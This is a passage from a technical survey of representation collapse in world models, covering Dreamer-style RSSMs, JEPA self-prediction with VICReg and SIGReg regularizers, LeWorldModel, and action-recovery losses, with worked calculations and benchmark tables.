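The memory hₜ in an RSSM never receives the current observation oₜ directly. Hafner and colleagues designed it this way to avoid "a deterministic shortcut from inputs to reconstructions". If hₜ could depend on oₜ, the decoder could reconstruct the image from hₜ alone. The posterior could then match the prior exactly, and the stochastic latent z would carry no information about oₜ beyond what hₜ already contains.

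When information about the observations can enter the model only through z, complete posterior collapse usually causes large reconstruction errors, because the model can base its reconstructions only on past actions. In a game that always starts the same way and has no randomness, however, the memory can learn to compute every frame from those actions, so the collapse does no harm until something unexpected happens.

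A decoder with its own source of information can also make z unnecessary. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) adds a latent variable to a video model pretrained on large amounts of robot and human footage. The latent is supposed to describe the motion in a clip, but the video model can already predict a likely continuation from the first frame. The new connections for the latent start with random weights, so training suppresses them and the model doesn't learn to use them.

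The collapse appeared within 2,000 training steps. In one clip, a robot's left arm picks up a tissue. The collapsed model predicted that the arm would move to a cup instead, and made the same prediction when given the latent from a version in which nothing moved. Training on pairs of continuations that could be distinguished only by the latent fixed the problem. Free bits would probably not have been enough here, because the decoder did not need the latent even when using it carried no penalty.

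### Why small objects can vanish

DreamerV2's latent states stay informative mainly because the model learns to reconstruct images from them. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from training these states, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.01, whereas stopping the reward loss lowered it only to 0.24. But the image loss weights each object by its effect on pixels rather than its importance to the task.

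DreamerV2 matched or beat earlier agents on most games but did poorly on Video Pinball. The researchers suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel and so has little influence on the reconstruction loss.

A simplified calculation shows how the KL term could make this worse. Suppose the ball can be at any of the 64 × 64 pixels and differs from the background by half the brightness range. Omitting it adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 to the reconstruction loss. If the prior is uniform over these positions, recording the ball's position takes ln 4096 = 8.3 nats. The posterior's share of the KL weight on Atari is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the penalty for recording the position is 0.17, which is larger than the 0.125 for omitting the ball.

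If the model already tracked the ball and could narrow its next position to nine pixels, recording it would add only 0.04 to the loss. Tracking the ball would then lower the total loss, but the prior can learn to predict the ball only if earlier latent states recorded it. Training can therefore settle on a model that leaves the ball out. The decoder-free *R2-Dreamer* reports large gains on tasks with tiny but important objects, which is consistent with the image loss being part of the problem.

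### Comparison with self-prediction collapse

The prior corresponds to the predictor in self-prediction, and the posterior to the encoder that supplies the target. DreamerV3's dynamics loss holds this target fixed, as stop-gradient does in self-prediction. Its representation loss changes the target to make it more predictable, the same pressure that shrank c in the two-state world.

Shrinking the means and the noise of the latent Gaussians together does not change the KL divergence between them, which is d²/(2s²) for two Gaussians with the same standard deviation s and means a distance d apart. Shrinking only the means lowers the KL term, but the noise then hides the differences between observations.

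The measurements described earlier can also miss posterior collapse. Samples from a collapsed posterior with variance 1 spread evenly in all directions, so their effective rank is high even though they contain only noise. Measuring the means of the posteriors, rather than samples from them, avoids this problem. A probe should also cover h, because the memory may still hold information from earlier steps when the current z carries no information.

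### Chance events and imagined futures

Games of chance allow a more direct test, because the correct KL value is known. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains an RSSM-style model on games with hidden information and measures the average KL divergence wherever the game makes a random draw. For K equally likely outcomes, a model that separates the outcomes and predicts their odds correctly has a KL of ln K (0.69 nats for a coin, 1.79 for a die). Posterior collapse drives the KL to zero.

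Values above ln K mean that the prior gives too little probability to the latent values the posterior selects. A small excess is normal, because the same outcome can have different latent values after different histories. The test is hard to apply outside games, because few other environments have known odds.

Information can also survive in the posterior but disappear from imagined futures. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) trained a probe to detect obstacles from the latent states of an RSSM in a driving task. The probe scored 0.85 on posterior states but 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent avoided all 28 obstacles when it received their coordinates separately, and none when it did not. The planner's uncertainty estimate did not reflect this loss of information.

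The posterior still contained much of the information, so this is not posterior collapse. The result comes from a single training run, and part of the drop may occur because imagined states differ from those the probe was trained on. But the steady decline with each imagined step suggests that the transition model is the main cause.

The training loss is as unreliable an indicator of these failures as it is in self-prediction. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models* (2026), the agent's reward collapsed in five of eight runs that used identical code, while the validation loss kept improving. On another task, Reacher, none of the eight runs failed. The collapse was in reward, so the result is not direct evidence of posterior collapse.

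### A variational JEPA

Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, keeps the random latent but drops the decoder. The predictor outputs a distribution over the next latent state, and an EMA copy of the encoder supplies a distribution q as the target. The loss is

L = E[−ln p(z′ | z)] + β KL(q(z′ | o′) ‖ N(0, I)),

where z′ is a draw from q and N(0, I) is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.

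Huang proves that a constant encoder cannot minimize this loss if the target distributions differ between observations. The proof doesn't show that the targets will keep differing, since if the encoder becomes constant, its EMA copy eventually does too. The KL term doesn't prevent this collapse, because it is zero when the encoder maps every observation to N(0, I).

The theorem also needs the unstated assumption that the current observation helps predict the target. If the target is only the result of the next coin flip, the targets vary, but a constant encoder predicts them as well as any other encoder.

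The experiment uses a linear system in which each observation is 20 numbers that mix a four-number signal with four slowly drifting distractors. Huang scaled up the distractors in steps. The latent state has only four numbers, so it cannot hold both the signal and the distractors in full. The table shows how well a linear probe recovered the signal on test data, measured by R².

| Model | No distractor | Scale 4 | Scale 8 |
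|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs the current observation | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Predicts the next observation | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Plain JEPA with an anti-collapse regularizer | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Variational JEPA | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Variational JEPA with an added prior | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

At scale 8, the probe recovered the distractors with an R² of 0.62 from the reconstructing model and 0.25 from the variational JEPA. The reconstructing model did use its latent, but it stored distractors there. Reconstruction favours whatever varies most, which was increasingly the distractors. Huang describes their variance as up to 64 times the signal's, but the reported signal-to-noise ratio of −2.2 decibels corresponds to about 1.7 times.

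The results favour latent prediction over reconstruction in this setting, but they don't show that the variational loss is better than an ordinary regularizer. The plain JEPA scored highest at the largest scale. Huang reports that it sometimes collapsed with other random seeds while the variational versions were more stable, but the table covers only one seed. None of the models had an RSSM's memory, so the experiment doesn't show how well Dreamer would perform with the same distractors.

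## The view that the spread of latent states must be enforced

The plain JEPA in Huang's experiment had no decoder or reward and relied on an anti-collapse regularizer instead. According to the third view, self-predicting models need such a loss term.

The argument is that a loss should be changed if its minimum is useless. Stop-gradient does not remove the constant solution, so it works only if training never reaches that solution. Tang and colleagues could prove this only for an ideal predictor and very small steps. Maes and colleagues add that training with stop-gradient and EMA targets does not, in general, minimize any well-defined loss. Rewards can rule out a constant encoder, but many recorded datasets contain no rewards, whereas a penalty on too little spread needs only the latent states.

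### Variance and covariance penalties

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced one such penalty in *VICReg* (2021), a method for learning from images without labels. For a batch of latent states with d numbers each, it has two terms:

variance term = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Varⱼ + 0.0001))

covariance term = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The variance term penalizes every dimension whose standard deviation is below 1. A constant encoder incurs the maximum penalty, 0.99. The covariance term penalizes dimensions that vary together. The earlier encoder that wrote the same value into both dimensions incurs no variance penalty but a covariance penalty of 1. The covariance term would not be enough by itself, because a constant encoder has zero covariance and would incur no penalty.

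The two-state world shows why the variance term uses the standard deviation. The latent values there are c and −c, so their standard deviation is c, and the prediction loss is 0.36c². If the penalty has weight α, the total for c between 0 and 1 is about

0.36c² + α(1 − c).

The total, 0.36c² + α(1 − c), is smallest at c = α/0.72, or at c = 1 if the weight α is 0.72 or more. Even a weight of 0.1 stops the shrinking at c = 0.14. If the variance replaced the standard deviation, the total would be 0.36c² + α(1 − c²), and c would still shrink to zero for any weight below 0.36.

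VICReg's variance and covariance terms can both be zero even when one dimension adds no information to another. Suppose x has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the encoder outputs x and (x² − 1)/√2. Both outputs have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, but the second is a function of the first, so all the latent states lie on a parabola. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that VICReg in effect maximizes an upper bound on the entropy of the latent states, and raising the bound doesn't guarantee that the entropy rises. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often trained encoders raise the bound without raising the entropy.

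### PLDM

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a VICReg-style loss in the world model PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model). The predictor starts from the first encoded image and predicts the following latent states from the recorded actions. PLDM plans as LeWorldModel does, except that it sums the latent distances to the goal over all steps.

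Maes and colleagues write the full loss with seven terms: the prediction error, variance and covariance penalties across a batch, the same two penalties across the time steps of each clip, a term that keeps consecutive latent states close together, and an inverse dynamics loss.

Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five methods that learn a policy from the same recordings. With good data from a two-room navigation task, PLDM had the lowest success rate, 80 percent, while the best method reached 100 percent. When no recorded path went through the door, PLDM succeeded 34 percent of the time, the best method still reached 100 percent, and the other four fell to between 8 and 26 percent. PLDM's main advantage was that it generalized best to mazes with unfamiliar layouts. These results support planning with a latent model, but they don't isolate the effect of the regularizer.

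Terver and colleagues isolated the effect of enforcing spread, using a similar model and walls whose positions varied. The full model reached 97 percent of its goals, compared with 47 percent without the variance term and 46 percent without the covariance term. Removing the inverse dynamics loss lowered success to 1 percent. Enforcing spread therefore helped in this task, but it was not enough without the inverse dynamics loss.

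### How SIGReg works

Balestriero and LeCun introduced SIGReg in *LeJEPA* (2025). Where VICReg constrains only variances and covariances, SIGReg compares the whole distribution of latent states with a Gaussian that has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Such a comparison is difficult with hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg reduces it to many one-dimensional ones:

1. Draw M random directions, each a vector u of length 1.
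2. Project the N latent states in the batch onto each direction, which gives N numbers hₙ = zₙ · u.
3. Compute the characteristic function of these numbers, φ(t) = (1/N) Σ exp(i t hₙ). It is an average of cosines and sines at frequency t, and two distributions are identical if their characteristic functions agree at every t.
4. Compare it with the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, exp(−t²/2), by integrating the weighted squared difference over t.
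5. Average the results over the M directions.

The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies the projections. If a distribution's projection onto every direction is a standard Gaussian, the full distribution is also a standard Gaussian.

If every latent state is zero, φ(t) is 1 at every frequency t. At t = 2 the standard Gaussian's value is 0.14, so the squared difference is 0.75. SIGReg also penalizes the parabola, because the values of x² − 1 are skewed.

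*LeJEPA* proves that this Gaussian distribution minimizes the worst-case error on later tasks not known in advance. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that real tasks are not the worst case and that SIGReg often fails to produce the Gaussian.

To test the second point, they confined batches of vectors to a subspace and optimized them to minimize SIGReg. With 256 vectors in 64 dimensions, SIGReg's test accepted all batches of rank 48 and 90 percent of those of rank 32. Using more random directions didn't help, but with 1,024 vectors the test rejected rank 48.

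If latent states use only r of their d dimensions, with equal variance in each, their variance along a random direction depends on the direction. The squared relative variation between directions is 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), while sampling noise in a batch of N states contributes about 2/N. SIGReg can detect the collapse only if these two quantities clearly differ. LeWorldModel applies SIGReg to batches of 128 latent states, each with 192 dimensions. If half the dimensions were unused, the variation between directions would be 0.010 and the noise 0.016, so SIGReg could hardly detect the collapse from a single batch.

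An encoder has to satisfy the penalty on many batches, which makes it harder to exploit any one of them. But Das and Chaudhari found that image encoders trained with SIGReg had participation ratios far below their full number of dimensions. Training with SIGReg is therefore better evidence that an encoder has avoided complete collapse than that it has avoided dimensional collapse.

Their other objection is that the two losses conflict. When two views of an image are hard to match, shortening their vectors reduces the error, so ambiguous images get shorter vectors. But a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction requires a vector's length to be independent of its direction. In their image experiments, a replacement regularizer reached 81.0 percent accuracy without a term for this independence and 80.0 percent with it, compared with 78.9 percent for SIGReg. Nobody has yet shown that the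 same holds for world models.

### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues released in March 2026, has only two loss terms:

L = ‖predicted next latent state − actual next latent state‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg

Gradients flow through both the target and the prediction, without stop-gradient or an EMA copy. The encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million weights. The predictor is another transformer, with about 10 million weights, and receives up to three past latent states and the actions. The encoder's last layer rescales each vector, which interferes with SIGReg, so Maes and colleagues added another layer after it. The model trains in a few hours on one graphics processor.

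They tested it on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T), moving a cube with a robot arm, reaching with a two-joint arm, and navigating two rooms. Each goal was an image from later in the same recorded episode, usually 25 steps ahead, so the tests cover only short plans close to the training data.

LeWorldModel beat PLDM and a model called DINO-WM on the Push-T and reaching tasks. DINO-WM did slightly better on the cube task, and both other models did better on the two-room task. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM and about as fast as PLDM. The table shows success rates on Push-T, including those for versions of LeWorldModel with one part changed.

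| Model | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96 |
| DINO-WM | 92 |
| PLDM | 78 |
| LeWorldModel with a convolutional encoder | 94 |
| LeWorldModel with an added image reconstruction loss | 86 |
| LeWorldModel with a smaller predictor | 81 |
| LeWorldModel without dropout in the predictor | 78 |

Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered success as much as switching to PLDM, so the regularizer may account for only part of LeWorldModel's lead. The lead also depended on the planner, and with one based on the Adam optimizer, the scores were 84 and 80 percent. PLDM ran in these tests without its inverse dynamics loss because a search over 256 settings on Push-T had set the weight of that loss to zero.

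The strongest practical argument for SIGReg is that it is easier to tune. LeWorldModel has one important weight, while PLDM has six weights. LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T stayed above 80 percent for values of that weight from 0.01 to 0.2, but fell sharply at 0.5. Terver and colleagues found a similar difference in image recognition, where SIGReg averaged 89 percent accuracy over the settings they tried and VICReg averaged 85 percent, although the two methods' best results were only a point apart. SIGReg's accuracy still dropped to 27 percent when its weight was a hundredth of the best value.

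Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWorldModel did poorly in the two rooms because the agent's situation there has so few degrees of freedom. SIGReg pushes the latent states to vary in 192 directions, while the agent's position has only two coordinates. But a linear probe recovered the position from both LeWorldModel and PLDM with a correlation of 0.996. LeWorldModel's latent states did encode the position, so the cause may lie in the predictor or in how the planner uses latent distances.

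### Freezing the encoder instead

DINO-WM avoids collapse by freezing its encoder, DINOv2, a vision network already trained on more than 100 million images. It trains only the predictor, so the prediction loss cannot reduce the spread of the targets. V-JEPA 2 takes a similar approach with an encoder trained on video.

When the encoder is frozen, whoever trained it has already dealt with collapse. V-JEPA encoders, for example, are trained with stop-gradient and EMA targets. The world model then depends on whatever information the encoder retains. A frozen encoder can also require more compute, since DINO-WM represents each image with about 200 times as many vectors as LeWorldModel.

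Neither approach retained more information in every case. On the cube task, the correlation between a linear probe's output and the gripper's rotation was 0.83 for DINO-WM, 0.12 for LeWorldModel and 0.06 for PLDM. LeWorldModel and PLDM enforced spread with SIGReg and VICReg, but their latent states did not encode the rotation in a usable form. In the two-room task, the agent's position was easier to read linearly from LeWorldModel than from DINO-WM, with correlations of 0.996 and 0.82, though a nonlinear probe recovered it almost perfectly from both. Large-scale training on varied images probably helps most with details that matter little for predicting the next latent state.

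### When enforced spread recovers the world's variables

An encoder with well-spread latent states could still scramble the facts it records. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give conditions under which it cannot. Let s be the n true variables of the world, such as positions and angles. An unknown process turns s into an observation, and the encoder turns the observation into a latent state z. The theorem assumes the following:

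- The true variables are independent, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution.
- They change according to s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable.
- The latent state has exactly n numbers, and their distribution is exactly the Gaussian that SIGReg aims for.

Under these assumptions, the alignment loss E‖z′ − z‖² is at least 2(1 − ρ)n. It reaches this minimum only if z = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection. In that case, the encoder has undone the unknown process, and each latent number is a linear combination of the true variables.

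The proof uses the same idea as the spectral theory of self-prediction. For a Gaussian variable that changes in this way, the patterns that one step only rescales are polynomials, and the one of degree k has eigenvalue ρᵏ. If ρ = 0.9, a straight line has eigenvalue 0.9 and a parabola 0.81. A latent number with variance 1 adds 2(1 − eigenvalue) to the loss, which is 0.2 for the line and 0.38 for the parabola. Any curvature therefore raises the loss. Requiring variance 1 excludes the constant pattern.

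The proof needs only equal variances and zero covariances, so it covers VICReg as well as SIGReg. But it also requires all variables to share the same ρ. Suppose one variable has ρ = 0.99 and another 0.9. A parabola in the slow variable has eigenvalue 0.98, higher than the 0.9 of a straight line in the fast one. An encoder that outputs two numbers, constrained only by variance and covariance, would have a loss of 0.06 if it stored the slow variable twice, as a line and as a parabola, and 0.22 if it stored both variables. Minimizing the loss would therefore lead to selective collapse, with the fast variable dropped. SIGReg would penalize the parabola, but Toso and colleagues' proof shows that it can also let an encoder drop variables needed for control.

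Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds with independent variables, a distribution that stays the same over time, and noise that adds to each variable's movement. If all the best encoders whose outputs have equal variances and zero covariances are linear in such a world, the true variables must be Gaussian.

In simulations that met the assumptions, linear probes recovered the true variables from latent states with an R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables, with both SIGReg and VICReg. With 4,096 variables and a batch of 256, R² fell to about 0.66, and a batch of 1,024 restored it for SIGReg. The theorem doesn't include a predictor or actions, and LeWorldModel has both. Adding a predictor barely changed recovery in a test with eight variables, but a flexible predictor could in principle compensate for a distorted encoder, so the proof doesn't extend to that case.

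Because a rotation leaves distances unchanged, Klindt and colleagues can prove that planning in the latent space gives the same plans as planning with the true variables, provided that rotation doesn't change the cost either. This covers costs such as distance to a goal, but not costs that weight one variable more than another.

### Recovering individual variables

After a rotation, a single latent number can still mix several facts. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should move a cup but not the knife beside it. If one latent number combines both positions, changing it moves both objects. No test of the latent distribution can undo this mixing, because rotating a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction leaves its distribution unchanged.

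DSReg uses the observations instead. Each true variable affects certain pixels or sensor readings, which Zheng and colleagues call its footprint. Their method freezes a trained encoder and estimates how each part of the observation changes with each latent number near a set of sample points. It then searches for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects.

Suppose two variables each control a different sensor with strength 1. When each latent number matches one variable, the absolute effects add up to 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each latent number affects both sensors with strength 0.71, and the sum is 2.83. Minimizing the sum recovers the original variables.

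The theorem behind DSReg applies to minimizing the number of nonzero effects rather than their sum. This recovers every variable, though not the variables' signs or order, if no two variables affect exactly the same readings and the effects of different variables don't cancel out. The sets of affected readings may overlap, and one may contain another, as when lighting affects the whole image and a cup only part of it. If two variables affect exactly the same readings, the method can't separate them.

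In simulated scenes, DSReg matched a comparison method that chose the rotation using the true variables. It also improved results on all six tests in which a controller, predictor or monitor could use only a few latent numbers. Zheng and colleagues have not tried it on a physical robot. A rotation adds no information, so DSReg can't restore anything the encoder left out.

### States that are not Gaussian

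Real variables often violate the theorem's assumptions. A door is usually either open or closed, joints have limits, and a trained agent visits some places far more often than others. Klindt and colleagues reply that many important variables combine many small effects and so tend towards a Gaussian distribution. They also offer a version of the theorem for imperfect training. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds its minimum, and let ε measure how far the covariance matrix is from the ideal one. Then some rotation Q satisfies

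E‖z − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.14. At ρ = 0.99, the same δ and ε give a bound of 1.93, which is too large to be useful for a single variable with variance 1. Consecutive video frames are nearly alike, so ρ is close to 1 and the loss must be very close to its minimum for the bound to be useful.

The statement of this version still assumes a Gaussian world, although Klindt and colleagues write that it does not need their arguments for Gaussian variables. It allows for errors in training but not for true variables with some other distribution, so it addresses only part of the objection.

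Their experiment with a two-joint robot arm shows how much the distribution can matter. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² reached 0.95. They then kept the images and type of encoder the same but used recordings of the arm under a trained policy. For consecutive frames, a linear probe recovered one joint with an R² of 0.71 and the other not at all. For frames eight steps apart, the values were 0.80 and 0.78. Predicting the latent states from the angles never gave an R² above 0.5, so the encoder had distorted the angles as well as losing some information.

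The joint that disappeared was the slightly faster one, which fits the example with two values of ρ. But at longer gaps that joint was the easier one to recover, so speed can't be the whole explanation. The recordings violated several assumptions at once, and the experiment does not show which violation made the joint disappear.

Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk that covers all directions equally. A simulated arm can do this, but a random walk may be dangerous for a real robot and may never reach states that require skill, such as holding a cube in the air.

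## The view that actions should determine what is kept

A spread penalty makes latent states vary, but it doesn't determine what the variation represents. The fourth view is that actions should determine this, so the encoder should keep the parts of the world that the agent can change. Recordings of an agent's behaviour normally include the actions needed to train such an encoder.

The usual tool is an inverse dynamics loss. A small network h receives the latent states before and after a step and estimates the action taken in between. *Sensorimotor World Models* adds this loss to self-prediction:

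L = ‖g(z, a) − z′‖² + λ‖h(z, z′) − a‖²

where λ is the weight of the added loss. Both terms train the encoder, and the model has no stop-gradient, EMA target or spread penalty. After training, the planner uses only the encoder and the predictor g.

With a constant encoder, h receives the same input at every step and can output only one value. The best value is the average action, which leaves an error equal to the variance of the actions. In the earlier two-state world, where the actions −1 (stay) and +1 (switch) are equally likely, this error is 1. An encoder that maps the two states to c and −c has an inverse dynamics loss of zero, because h can compute −zz′/c², which equals the action.

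This works for every c above zero, so the loss rules out the constant encoder but sets no minimum size for the latent states. If the world is partly random, a smaller c still lowers the prediction loss. In practice h limits the shrinking, since at c = 0.01 it would have to learn to multiply zz′ by 10,000.

### How an encoder can lose an unstable mode

Control theory makes it possible to say exactly which facts some tasks require. A mode of a linear system is a direction in which the state, without control, is multiplied by a fixed number at each step. The mode is unstable if that number is larger than 1 in absolute value. A pole balanced on a cart has one, because a small tilt keeps growing unless a controller corrects it. In the smallest example that Toso and colleagues use, an unstable mode u and a stable mode s follow

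u′ = 1.25u + a
s′ = 0.85s + 0.6a

Without control, 20 steps make a disturbance in u 87 times as large and reduce one in s to 4 percent of its size.

The proof by Toso and colleagues that self-prediction with SIGReg can lose every unstable mode, outlined earlier, uses the same split, but u and s are now vectors:

u′ = A_u u + Δs + B_u a
s′ = A_s s + B_s a

The stable part doesn't depend on u. Let the encoder record only z = Ms, where M is an invertible matrix. Substituting s = M⁻¹z gives

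z′ = M A_s M⁻¹ z + M B_s a

so a linear predictor is always right and the prediction loss is zero. If s has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, setting M = Σ^(−1/2) gives z a standard Gaussian distribution, which minimizes SIGReg. Both losses are then at their minimum, and u is missing from the latent state.

No controller that uses only latent states can make up for this. Suppose the system starts twice with the same s but a different u. The latent states are identical in both runs, so the controller takes the same actions. The difference between the two values of u then grows as it would without a controller, and at most one of the runs can settle. Toso and colleagues also prove the converse, that a stabilizing controller exists if actions can stabilize the system and the latent states over time reveal every mode that doesn't die out by itself.

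The two losses need not favour this encoder, since an encoder that records only u can do just as well on both in the two-mode example. The proof also needs a latent space smaller than the state, because a linear encoder with two latent numbers would have to keep both modes to achieve equal spread. Toso and colleagues trained linear examples with one latent number for two state variables, and with three for the four variables of a simplified cart and pole. In the two-mode example, the starting states varied 30 times as much along s as along u. Toso and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since data from a policy that avoids accidents rarely include large deviations in an unstable direction.

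### Recovering a sequence of actions

Recovering single actions would not fix the two-mode example. An encoder that records only s allows h to compute a = (s′ − 0.85s)/0.6, so its inverse dynamics loss is zero too. Toso and colleagues instead train a network D to recover a sequence of H actions from the first and last latent states:

L = (1/H) Σₖ ‖D(z₀, z_H)ₖ − aₖ‖²

where k runs from 0 to H − 1. They then prove that exact recovery forces the encoder to keep every direction that actions can reach within H steps.

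Let the state follow x′ = Ax + Ba, and let the encoder be z = Fx. After H steps, the state is Aᴴx₀ + Cq, where q lists all the actions and C = (Aᴴ⁻¹B, …, AB, B). The reachable directions are those of the form Cq. The last latent state is

z_H = FAᴴx₀ + FCq

so from a given starting state, the actions affect it only through FC. If a linear D (plus a constant) recovers every q from an open set of action sequences, then FCq can be zero only when q is zero. A reachable direction v = Cq that the encoder dropped would have Fv = FCq = 0. It would follow that q = 0 and v = 0, so the encoder has not dropped any such direction.

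The theorem requires actions that vary freely from almost every starting state. It also requires that the H actions together contain no more numbers than the latent state or the physical state. In the two-mode example, a single step can reach only multiples of u = 1, s = 0.6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the purely unstable direction is kept. Two steps reach every direction, but recovering two actions exactly takes two latent numbers, so nothing is compressed. The same is true of any linear system whose action is a single number that influences every mode, because the unstable direction can be reached only when H equals the number of state variables. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the two linear examples, although the latent controllers trained with the new loss stabilized both.

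A second theorem may explain why. As H grows, the directions in which random actions spread the state most converge to the unstable ones. In the two-mode example, actions with variance 1 create a variance of 1 along u and 0.36 along s after one step, and 152 along u and 1.2 along s after ten. The theorem describes the physical system, not the training. With one latent number and independent actions of equal variance, recording either u or s leaves (H − 1)/H of the action variance unexplained, so the loss at its minimum does not favour u. Training probably finds u because it carries the larger signal.

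### CartPole, Walker2D and PointMaze

Toso and colleagues then trained neural networks with 192-dimensional latent states on three simulated tasks, with one training run per model and ten trials per test. In CartPole, the agent must keep a pole upright for 300 steps. One controller, a linear-quadratic regulator, approximates the predictor with a linear model near the upright position and uses that model to compute a feedback rule. This controller succeeded in all ten trials when the network was trained with the action-sequence loss, and in none when it was trained with SIGReg.

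However, a planner that samples action sequences and replans at every step succeeded in all ten trials with both models. If the SIGReg encoder had dropped the unstable mode, no controller that relied on its latent states could have done this. The regulator therefore probably failed because of poor local predictions rather than selective collapse. Toso and colleagues also conclude that the SIGReg models kept enough information for replanning.

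The encoder received the cart's and pole's positions and velocities as numbers alongside the images, so it did not have to extract them from pixels. Removing these numbers from models built on a frozen image encoder reduced success to zero with every controller.

The advantage was larger in Walker2D, where a two-legged robot has to walk. The robot covered an average of 9.15 metres with the action-sequence loss, 0.06 metres with SIGReg, and 14.43 metres when the planner used the real simulator. The planner started its search from the actions of a trained walking policy. PointMaze, in which a point moves through a U-shaped maze, has no unstable modes. The sampling planner succeeded there in 90 to 100 percent of trials with SIGReg and with every form of action recovery, a difference too small to interpret with ten trials.

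### Regression, multiple choice and differences

*Sensorimotor World Models* shows in a simple setting what single-action recovery keeps. Its encoder represented each image with 64 numbers. The images showed two dots, one moved by the actions and one moving at random. Nearly all the variation in the latent states lay in two directions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot. The random dot provided no information about the action, and encoding it would have increased the prediction error.

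On the four tasks used to test LeWorldModel, this loss roughly matched SIGReg on three. On the fourth, moving a cube, it succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for SIGReg, over five training runs. It needed a different weight for each task, from 0.1 for the two rooms to 30 for Push-T. With a weight of 0.1 on Reacher, the task with the two-joint arm, planning performance was nearly random.

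*No Gaussian Required* makes action recovery a multiple-choice task. For each of the N transitions in a batch, h outputs an estimate âᵢ and has to match it to the right one of the batch's N actions:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)], with sᵢⱼ = −‖âᵢ − aⱼ‖² / (0.1m)

where m is the number of values in an action. With a constant encoder, every estimate is the same, so h assigns the same probabilities p₁ to p_N to the actions every time. Each action is correct once, which makes the loss the average of −ln pᵢ. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this average is at least ln N, the loss from guessing. For 100 transitions, that is 4.6.

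The paper compared this loss with SIGReg and with ordinary regression of the action, using the same encoder, predictor and planner, and one weight for all tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. In the Scene task, a robot arm operates a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube.

| Task | SIGReg | Regression | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 85.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
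| Reacher | 68.8 | 31.0 | 68.3 |
| Push-T | 93.2 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Cube | 66.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Scene | 58.0 | 75.3 | 80.0 |

On Reacher, one regression run reached 68 percent, while the other two collapsed, reaching 11.5 and 13.5 percent. The multiple-choice loss avoided collapse, though a better weight might also have helped regression, since *Sensorimotor World Models* used a weight of 5 on Reacher without trouble. On Scene, many goals were close to the starting state, and random actions succeeded 52 percent of the time in a single test, so SIGReg was barely better than chance. Neither model had collapsed, but the latent values had a standard deviation of about 0.24 with the multiple-choice loss and 0.99 with SIGReg, which fits the point that action recovery does not determine the scale.

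Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, change what the action network receives. Instead of both latent states, it gets only their difference:

L = ‖g(z, a) − z′‖² + λ‖D(z′ − z) − a‖²

In the version they tested, D recovers five actions from the difference between latent states five steps apart. This is meant to stop the network from predicting the action from a single state. In expert recordings of Push-T, for instance, the agent's position beside the block may be enough to predict which way it will push. The next table compares success rates with SIGReg, with both latent states as input, and with their difference as input, again over three runs.

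| Task | SIGReg | Both states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 74.9 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| Reacher | 79.9 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Push-T | 84.5 | 76.5 | 89.1 |
| Cube | 64.1 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The change mattered most on Push-T, where it raised the method's score from below SIGReg's to above it. But SIGReg scored 93.2 percent on Push-T in *No Gaussian Required* and 96 percent in the tests by Maes and colleagues, so the method's lead may depend on the training settings. The gain on the cube task is more convincing, because all three papers on action recovery found a gain of at least 12 percentage points there.

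### What actions leave out

Push-T is difficult for this view because the goal depends on the block, while most actions can be inferred from the agent's movement. Before contact, an action doesn't move the block. Linear probes in *No Gaussian Required* recovered the block's orientation with an R² of 0.51 from the multiple-choice model and 0.79 from the SIGReg model. This difficulty may also be why the search over PLDM's settings on Push-T set the weight of its inverse dynamics loss to zero.

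The encoder can lose information even about things the agent controls. In a puzzle with a grid of buttons, the probes recovered the buttons' states almost perfectly with SIGReg, but no better than chance with the multiple-choice loss. In a single training run, the success rate was 34 percent with the multiple-choice loss and 50 percent with SIGReg. The position of the arm reveals the action, so the buttons' states add little that is useful to h. Longer action sequences, as in the losses of Toso and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, give the encoder more to account for, but nobody has tested them on these puzzles.

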